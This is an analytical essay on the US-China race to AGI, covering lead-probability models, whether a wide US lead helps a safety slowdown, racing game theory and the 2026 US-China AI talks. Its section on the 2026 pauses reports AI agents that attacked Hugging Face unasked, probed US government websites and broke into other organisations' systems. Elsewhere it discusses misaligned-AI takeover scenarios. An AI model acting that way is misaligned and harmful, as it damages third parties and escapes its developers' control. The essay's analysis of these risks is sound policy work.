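| Change of method | 10% chance by then | 11% | 40% chance by then | 41% |

The adjustments lower China's chance if AGI comes soon, raise it if AGI comes late, and change the size of the lead. If AGI comes in two years, the expected lead is 11 months before the last two rows are applied, and the chance that it exceeds a year rises from 24 to 44 percent. The 44 percent figure is probably too high, because some adjustments overlap. For example, a laboratory that keeps its best model private and uses it for research appears in two rows.

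The table also leaves out a crash programme by either government. In late October, the median forecast of 91 people on Metaculus was that an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programme would begin in February 2028. Such a project would help whichever country pooled its chips first.

### Weighting by the date of AGI

A single probability requires a distribution over AGI dates. In a copy of Metaculus's question list saved on 26 October 2026, the median date for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. These dates divide the future into four periods, and the crowd considers AGI equally likely to arrive in each. The table takes one date from roughly the middle of each period, counting from December 2026. The first two rows use the two-year adjustments, the third uses a value halfway between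 the two-year and ten-year adjustments, and the last uses the ten-year adjustments. The chance of a change of method grows with the number of years.

| When AGI arrives | Years used | China first, simple model | China first, with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late March 2028 | 0.7 | 5% | 4% |
| March 2028 to November 2030 | 2.5 | 19% | 13% |
| November 2030 to October 2036 | 6.5 | 29% | 32% |
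| After October 2036 | 20 | 38% | 39% |
| **Average** | | **23%** | **22%** |

In the simple model, the United States has a 49 percent chance of being first to AGI by less than a year and a 28 percent chance of being first by more than a year. The adjustments barely change China's overall chance of being first, because their effects at early and late dates cancel out.

The dates themselves are shaky. Saved copies of Metaculus's question on the weakly general system disagree by more than a year:

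| Copy saved | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | April 2027 |
| 5 September 2025 | 1,516 | November 2027 |
| 20 June 2026 | About 1,700 | June 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 | September 2027 |

The September 2025 copy has fewer forecasters than the one saved five days earlier, so its contents must be older than its date suggests. In the newest copy, a quarter of the probability lies before 23 September 2026, which had already passed when the page was saved. Some forecasters may think an existing system qualifies, or they may not have updated their answers.

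The median date for the general system has also moved more than two years earlier since June. If AGI arrives on the median date, this change lowers China's chance in the simple model from 29 to 24 percent.

People who expect AGI soon should be more confident in the United States, because a seven-month lead has less time to disappear. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including AI lab leaders, expect AGI within one to four years. Over that period, China's chance in the simple model rises from 8 to 24 percent. Someone who expects AGI by the end of 2028 and thinks China will probably build it first has to dispute the estimate of the present lead, and even halving that estimate gives China only a 31 percent chance.

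### Comparison with crowds and experts

The model is less favourable to the United States than the Metaculus crowd, whose June forecast about laboratories left China at most 19 percent, or about 9 percent if the remainder is split evenly. China's weighted chance in the model falls closer to these figures if overtaking is hard (10 percent when the spread stops growing at six months) or if the drift is smaller (14 percent with a yearly spread of three months).

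Lin Junyang's January 2026 estimate of a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company will lead in three to five years is closer to this report's calculation. If the US lead was seven months at that time and changes randomly with a standard deviation of five months over a year, China has a 21 percent chance of leading after three years and 27 percent after five. The agreement is encouraging but proves little, because the five-month figure is itself a judgement.

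Many experts give only a lead, which the model can convert into a probability. David Sacks's estimate of "six to nine months", quoted by 80,000 Hours, implies a 10 to 20 percent chance that China reaches AGI first if AGI is two years away. The lead of three to six months given in Hindustan Times implies 20 to 34 percent. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months by 2028. The simple model gives that lead a 23 percent chance, but it does not assume the tighter controls that the scenario does.

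Overall, a 15 to 20 percent chance that China reaches AGI first seems reasonable. This is below the model's 23 percent because the lag has drifted by less than five months a year and because passing a leader is probably harder than catching up. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates. For the same reason, separate estimates of China's chances at two years and at ten are more useful than their average.

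### Common errors

The measured US lead of seven months already includes the effect of computing power, so only a future change in the chip gap justifies an adjustment. America's roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power implies a lead of 13 months. A forecaster who adds this to the measured lead counts computing power twice, starts from 20 months, and gives China well under a 1 percent chance of reaching AGI first if AGI comes in two years.

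People make the same mistake in China's favour when they add its researchers, electricity or data to its measured performance. The models' scores already reflect whatever those resources have contributed so far. Much of the electricity also goes to other uses, with industry taking almost two-thirds of it, according to Qian.

Other forecasters treat today's lag as fixed. If it stayed at seven months, China would have no chance of reaching AGI first, whenever AGI arrived. Replacing the lag estimate after every headline is just as serious a mistake. In July, Axios wrote that China had "erased" the American lead, though the same article said that new American models could restore some distance. In November, Ahmed wrote of a lag of up to nine months. A forecaster who accepted both claims and assumed AGI was two years away would have cut China's chance from 50 to 10 percent in four months. Using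 the measured lags of about five months in July and seven in November, the same forecaster would have cut it only from 24 to 16 percent.

Taking the forecast date for one definition of AGI and applying it to another can cause an equally large error, of almost 20 percentage points. In the simple model, China's chance of being first is 5 percent at Metaculus's median date for the weakly general system, September 2027, and 24 percent at its median date for the general system. Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, which would put China's chance of reaching superintelligence first at 21 percent.

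Finally, a probability alone doesn't show how large the lead is likely to be. With a seven-month lead and a yearly spread of five months, the United States has an 84 percent chance of being first in two years. A three-month lead with a yearly spread of 2.1 months gives the same chance. But the chance of a US lead of more than a year is 24 percent in the first case and about 0.1 percent in the second.

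## Whether a wide or a narrow US lead makes a slowdown for safety easier

American companies that are months ahead of China could slow down and use part of that lead to work on safety. Some people who worry about AI therefore want the widest possible lead. Others expect a wide lead to alarm China and leave the US government with little reason to negotiate, which would make a slowdown harder. Both groups mainly fear a failure of alignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals and its developers lose control of it.

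### The case for a wide lead

The argument has three premises:

1. Safety research is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then study the systems that matter.
2. A leader can slow down at that point and still finish first.
3. Each extra month of safety work makes a disaster less likely.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defends the first premise. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers today's models far more informative and believes that "an extra year or two" before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the same premise can also count against slowing down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),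 in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that if alignment research depends on better models, slower AI progress also means slower alignment progress.

The second premise is why many advocates of safety also favour export controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right. Amodei says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States. He supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

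AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives illustrative numbers for the third premise. In its example, AI takes a year and a half at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 percent. Strict regulation reduces that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

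Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts safety plans by how much time political support would make available.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments that cooperate internationally | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | Almost nobody; a small team works with limited computing power | Little or none |

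A seven-month lead over China falls within Plan C's range. But Plan C depends on a single company's lead, and that company's closest competitors are probably American. Plan C also has a modest goal, which is for the company to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, perhaps in a "janky" way.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a fictional example of using a lead to slow down for safety. The leading American company finds signs that its best model is misaligned, and an oversight committee votes to stop using it. Researchers go back to weaker models whose reasoning they can read. Meanwhile, the government transfers most of the computing power of rival American companies to the leading company, which helps it stay ahead of China.

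### The case for a narrow lead

A country that is far ahead has less reason to bargain, because it gives up more by accepting a joint limit. Its rival may fear that the leader will soon be able to dominate it. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants.

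War still seems unlikely because both countries have nuclear weapons, an attack might not destroy the other side's AI programme, and many officials dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think the danger of war would grow if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Sabotage is a less extreme response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which each country slows its AI development because others threaten to interfere with it. This works only while rivals can see and damage each other's projects, so security has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in that world, and equally high if the US government races to build advanced AI and establish control over it worldwide.

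A wide US lead might make China more willing to accept a deal and the United States less willing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which discusses a proposal for an international slowdown, notes that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. The United States would have less to give up with a lead of a few months than with a lead of several years, so the shorter lead may be better for negotiations.

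### Arms control and parity

People who prefer a narrow lead often say that countries agree to limit weapons when they are roughly equal. A few well-known cases partly support that claim.

| Proposal | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | America and Britain roughly level, Japan behind | Signed; Japan accepted 60 percent of the American limit on battleship tonnage |
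| Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | American monopoly on nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union rejected it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The US had more than six times as many warheads | Signed |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Rough parity in long-range missiles | Signed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Rough parity overall, but more Soviet missiles of the banned types | Signed; the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many |

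The 1972 agreements fit the claim best and the test ban fits it worst, probably because the ban restricted where countries could test and left the American advantage in place. The Baruch Plan failed when the American lead was greatest, but the United States proposed it and the Soviet Union refused. Moscow would have had to give up its bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons until controls were working.

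Parity therefore seems helpful but not necessary. Five hand-picked cases can't establish much more than that, and AI differs from missiles in two ways. Missile parity lasted for years because missiles take a long time to build, whereas two AI developers might be level for only a few weeks. States could also count missile silos by satellite, whereas Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count. They cite work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager on whether states could verify an agreement and would accept the monitoring. Parity would not be enough if states couldn't do so.

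### What the formal models imply

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

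A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team must reduce its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − Δ is larger than that, so the leader can afford

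safety = Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.3 allows 30 percent safety and a gap of 0.6 allows 60 percent. In a dead heat, the leader takes no precautions at all.

The gap can be read as a developer's lead divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. If that delay is 14 months, a seven-month lead is a gap of 0.5, which allows 50 percent safety when enmity is 1 and complete safety when enmity is 0.5.

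This result favours a wide lead, but it treats enmity as fixed. The case for a narrow lead depends on enmity growing with the gap. If doubling the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 60 percent. If enmity rises by less, the wider lead is safer. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a wider American lead would affect Chinese fears, although the answer could reverse the model's conclusion.

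The model also has a surprising result about information. The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give for capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

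Teams that don't know where they stand in the race can't tell when skipping safety precautions would win it. By this logic, accurate public estimates of the gap between the United States and China could be harmful. But a leader also needs to know the size of its lead to judge how long it can safely pause.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises newer models, and one of them, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion from the 2013 model about the effect of information. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The results may differ because these firms act repeatedly, so each needs some assurance that the other is holding back too. Teams in the 2013 model choose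 only once and can't respond to each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. This suggests that a wide lead could make the follower more reckless. That would matter if a Chinese laboratory could cause a catastrophe with a weaker system, but not in the 2013 model, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The participants were playing a simplified game, so the experiment is weak evidence about what governments or large companies would do.

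### How long a pause seven months would allow

A cautious leader would not plan to spend its whole measured lead.

| | Months |
|---|---|
| Measured American lead | 7 |
| Allowance for measurement error | −2 |
| Reserve to keep after the pause | −2 |
| **Lead that can be spent** | **3** |

The allowance for error reduces the lead to five months, the bottom of the plausible range. The reserve is a judgement about how much protection the United States would want against a Chinese breakthrough or the theft of a model. Counting American companies' unreleased models would add about a month.

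If China continues at its usual pace, it catches up by one month for every month the United States stops. The United States could therefore stop completely for three months, or its companies could work at half speed for six months and lose the same three months of progress.

This is far less than Amodei's year or two. With the same margins, a one-year pause would require a 16-month lead. In the simple model, where a seven-month lead drifts at random, the chance of a lead that long in two years is about 10 percent. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China insisted on racing, he would want American companies to go as slowly as they could without losing.

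### How a pause would slow the follower

AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less valuable secrets to steal.

The size of this effect can be estimated by splitting China's pace into two parts. One part comes from its own work and stays the same. The other comes from copying and shrinks in proportion to the American lead, because there is less left to copy:

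China's pace = own share + copying share × (current lead ÷ 7).

The two shares add up to 1, so with a seven-month lead China moves as fast as the United States normally does.

| Share of China's pace from its own work | Pause that uses up three months of lead | Pause after which China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Half | 3.4 months | 9.7 months |
| A quarter | 3.6 months | 12.9 months |
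| None | 3.9 months | Never |

Chinese laboratories copy American work, so a US pause would slow them too and reduce how much of its lead the United States loses. The reduction is slight in a short pause, because China starts it seven months behind and still has plenty of American work to learn from. It is larger in a long pause, when Chinese laboratories have absorbed most of what the Americans know. It would be smaller if American companies spent the pause releasing models they had been holding back.

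AI Futures Project considers a pause more valuable late in AI development, when stronger systems can help with alignment. But it notes that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, there is a case for pausing at a lower capability level, so that competitors have less to take. One of its proposals would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Chinese laboratories are roughly seven to nine months behind American ones, so their researchers could end up with AI assistants about as good as those American companies were allowed to use, although they would have fewer chips to run them on.

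### Rivalry among American companies

The three-month estimate assumes that all the leading American companies stop together. OpenAI held the American record on Epoch AI's index in April 2026 and Anthropic held it in June, so the leading company is probably only one or two months ahead of its closest rival. After the same allowances for error and a reserve, a company acting alone would have no time left for a slowdown.

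A wider national lead doesn't remove competition between US companies. A company that faced no threat from China could still lose customers to a domestic competitor, and it might use a longer lead to build more capable models instead of safer ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to the AI narrative, so investors also have a lot to lose from a slowdown.

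In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support international work on tools for slowing frontier AI. They said every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone (text in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

A government rule could bind every American company at once. AI Futures Project suggests one that would have companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. But the US government would have to want such a rule. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would use a lead for safety, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance in AI and shown little concern for alignment.

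In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he believes that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better safety practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that a company that is behind can still influence its competitors' safety practices, though less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi takes that as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to lead at all.

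### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised that policy so that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new condition follows the argument for a wide lead, but it depends on Anthropic's own lead rather than the US lead over China. If OpenAI were a few weeks behind, that could rule out a pause even if every Chinese laboratory were a year behind.

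Companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

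OpenAI went further in late September and paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions are evidence that companies will stop some work even without a large lead over each other. They are weaker evidence that a company would give up a lead to prevent a future danger, because each pause followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company or harmed someone else. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but he does not say how many months it lost.

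The pauses have had no visible effect on the American lead over China, which was measured at about five months in July and seven in November. But limits on rented chips and defences against distillation were holding China back over the same period, and they could have hidden a small reduction in the lead caused by the pauses.

A two-week pause would be hard to detect, because the frontier usually gains only about half a point on Epoch AI's index in that time, and the uncertainty interval for Kimi K3's score is five points wide. If one American company pauses while another continues, the national lead may not shrink. If an American company shelves a release, the gap between public models looks smaller, but the company still has the same capabilities in house.

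The backward-looking measure of lag would also be slow to show how much a pause had reduced the US lead. A pause in August 2026 can affect the measure only once Chinese models reach the level American models had that month. At the average delay of six and a half months, that would happen around March 2027.

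## How the forecasts are used to argue for racing or cooperating

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Americans drew different lessons from it. David Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed politicians who were banning data centres, adding state regulations and proposing that federal agencies approve frontier models in advance, ANI reported. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, while Gary Marcus questioned $1 trillion of American spending on AI, given how much less China spends. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

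In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that regulation is the reason. He thinks the United States should at least consider working with China on AI for the global good.

People also use the opposite estimate, a wide American lead, to support opposite policies.

| | Argument for pressing on | Argument for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | Regulation could cost the US its lead | Either side could lose, so both should negotiate now |
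| Wide lead | The US is winning and should stay ahead | The US can afford to slow down or offer China a deal |

Donald Trump has argued for both racing and cooperating on the basis of a wide American lead. In November 2026 he said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. The same month he said that the United States was "leading in AI by a lot" and that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety regulations, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

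An estimate of the lead supports a policy only alongside a claim about the policy's effects. Sacks's argument depends on regulation slowing American laboratories enough to matter. In the simple model, a rule that delayed them by one month would raise China's chance of being first from 16 to 20 percent if AGI is two years away. Kimi K3's release doesn't show that any rule delayed them, and the federal agencies can't have done so because politicians had only proposed them.

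### The argument for racing

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and called an American and allied victory "imperative". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who quote both documents, define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A country that races avoids rules that would slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rival's.

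The full argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build AGI soon.
2. The country that controls AGI first will gain decisive power over the others.
3. China is trying to be first, or soon will be.
4. An American victory would be better than a Chinese one.
5. Racing makes an American victory more likely, by enough to outweigh the added danger.

Many forecasters accept that AGI could arrive soon, but the Metaculus crowd gives a 25% chance that it will arrive after October 2036. A crash programme makes most sense if AGI arrives early. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the United States could take extra risks for a decade and still face a China with plenty of its own chips.

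### Whether being first gives decisive power

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one country dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains how AGI might provide one. AI systems would take over AI research, so the leading country would improve its AI faster and extend its lead. It would then use those systems to design weapons and defences that no rival could match, perhaps including a defence against nuclear missiles. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if this happens quickly.

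At today's pace, a seven-month lead is far too small to give a country a decisive advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro came out seven months after GPT-5 and scored about nine points higher on Epoch AI's index, but a country with the newer model could not dominate one with the older. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may require a lead of many capability levels rather than one. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which a country still has to manufacture.

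A rival could also steal the technology. Observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the most capable governments. Nuclear weapons may remain an effective deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect these weapons even from a superintelligent opponent.

Supporters of racing can reply that if AI greatly sped up research, a lead of a few months would be worth far more than it is at today's pace. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such rapid progress would make it harder for people to stay in control of AI, and a country that loses control has no advantage over anyone. A decisive lead therefore requires both a very large speed-up and laboratories that can manage it safely.

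### What China is trying to do

The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government isn't racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence of such a race in Chinese rhetoric or in public information about investment. They add that in a real race they would expect governments to invest much more in frontier models, researchers to stop moving between countries, and laboratories to keep their model weights secret. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

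This fits CNAS's finding that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, and the view that Beijing cares more about using AI in factories and public services than about AGI. Military adoption is also a priority. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says that China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their adversaries. An army can pursue that aim with systems well short of AGI.

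Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. Such a company could build AGI first even if Beijing had never decided to race, just as an American company could without a Manhattan Project. The government's aims are therefore only a rough guide to China's chances, and are more useful for predicting how China would respond to American policy.

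People who favour racing can object that governments change their aims faster than their rivals can build data centres, so waiting for proof is dangerous. This is a good reason to maintain a lead and watch for signs that China is pooling its chips or hiding its research. It is a weaker reason for a crash programme, because the United States already receives more than 70 percent of the world's new AI computing power.

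### Whether an American victory would be better

The moral case for an American victory is that a democracy is less likely to use overwhelming power to oppress people at home or abroad. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance of AI the technology's "single greatest risk" because it believes Beijing sees AI as a tool for controlling people. Amodei has written that democracies might turn an AI lead into a lasting advantage, which he called an "eternal 1991".

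The argument from national self-interest applies equally to China. A Chinese official who believed that AGI gives its first owner decisive power would have good reason to fear an American victory. The phrase "eternal 1991" would be unlikely to reassure that official, because China's leaders have long treated the Soviet collapse that year as a warning.

Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. China would have to trust a promise that the United States could later break with few consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that can't make such a promise credible gives its rivals a reason to attack before it wins.

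China officially supports cooperation with the United States. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This position also suits China, since joint limits would hold back the leader more than the follower.

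An American victory might not benefit most Americans. A small group that controlled AGI could use it to take power, and Amadori and colleagues note that the winning country might not remain stable. If the winner's AI escaped human control, it would hardly matter which country had built it. Someone who values political freedom can still reasonably prefer an American victory, but that preference is also a reason to develop AGI safely.

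### What racing gains and what it risks

Suppose an American victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0 and a Chinese victory is worth v, somewhere between the two. Then

value = (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance US is first + v × chance China is first).

The table assumes that the chance of catastrophe without a race is 10 percent, whichever country is first, and that racing by the United States halves China's chance of being first. The last two columns show how many percentage points of extra catastrophe risk would cancel out the benefit of racing.

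| China's chance without a race | China's chance if the US races | Break-even risk if v = 0 | Break-even risk if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 4.7 points |
| 40% | 20% | 22.5 points | 10 points |

If China has a 20 percent chance of being first, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 5 to 10 percentage points of risk. This threshold is lower when the United States is further ahead, because it then gains less by racing. But the calculation assumes that China doesn't respond. If China also raced and its chance returned to 20 percent, the United States would have taken the extra risk without gaining anything.

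Nobody has measured how much danger racing would add, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible sources: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI by the people who control it, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical alignment research directly addresses only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which are harder to speed up than software development.

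Racing could also make the technical research harder. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple scores to show how these risks change the choice facing each country. They intend the order of the scores to matter more than their size.

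| Score for one country | Neither races | Only it races | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that AGI gives decisive power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the last row, it gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing no longer dominates. But racing still never scores lower than holding back, so their case against racing also depends on the extra benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety, or the danger that racing will provoke the rival.

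Suppose those benefits raise the score for "neither races" from 3 to 4. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, a country should hold back when

4q > 3q + (1 − q), or q > 50 percent.

The exact threshold depends on the invented scores, but the result shows why evidence about China's aims matters. It also shows that an agreement must let each side check that the other is holding back, and must ensure that a side loses more than it gains by cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such an agreement, so supporters of racing can fairly say that the alternative doesn't exist yet.

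### How a forecast can change its own outcome

A forecast that China is racing can help start a race. If American officials believe it and launch a crash programme, Chinese officials may conclude that they need one too. The forecast then looks correct, although China might not have raced otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a serious danger because they think the race hasn't begun.

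A forecast that China is about to catch up can prevent what it predicts. Alarm over Kimi K3 led to threats of sanctions and reports that Washington might restrict Chinese models. Measures like these could slow Chinese laboratories and widen the American lead. But tighter controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, which could narrow the lead later. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but warned that in that case "they'll make them themselves".

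Secrecy makes these effects harder to observe. A laboratory that thinks it is in a close race has a reason to hide its methods and best models. Hiding them makes copying harder, which favours the leader, but each side also knows less about the other and may assume the worst.

In the simple model, if alarm about China led to controls that added two months to the American lead, China's chance of being first in two years would fall from 16 to 10 percent. If talk of a race led Beijing to pool its chips, and the lead shrank to three months, China's chance would rise to 34 percent. A forecaster whose work may influence policy should therefore publish separate estimates for different policies. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the forecast already allows for policy reactions to it.

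### The talks of autumn 2026

After Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The two governments also used different terms. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" but said it respected the American wording.

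Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips.

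Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump announced that the two countries would also create "joint guardrails", which KJZZ describes as a new position for him. But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

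Neither government seems to have published results from a separate session of the dialogue or any of the testing methods Bessent mentioned. The known results of the November exchange are therefore a spoken agreement on military AI and a promise of further rules.

Neither result slows the race to AGI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In July, employees of frontier companies had asked for much more in their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

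Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. His view counts against the idea that a narrow lead encourages negotiation, although he still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

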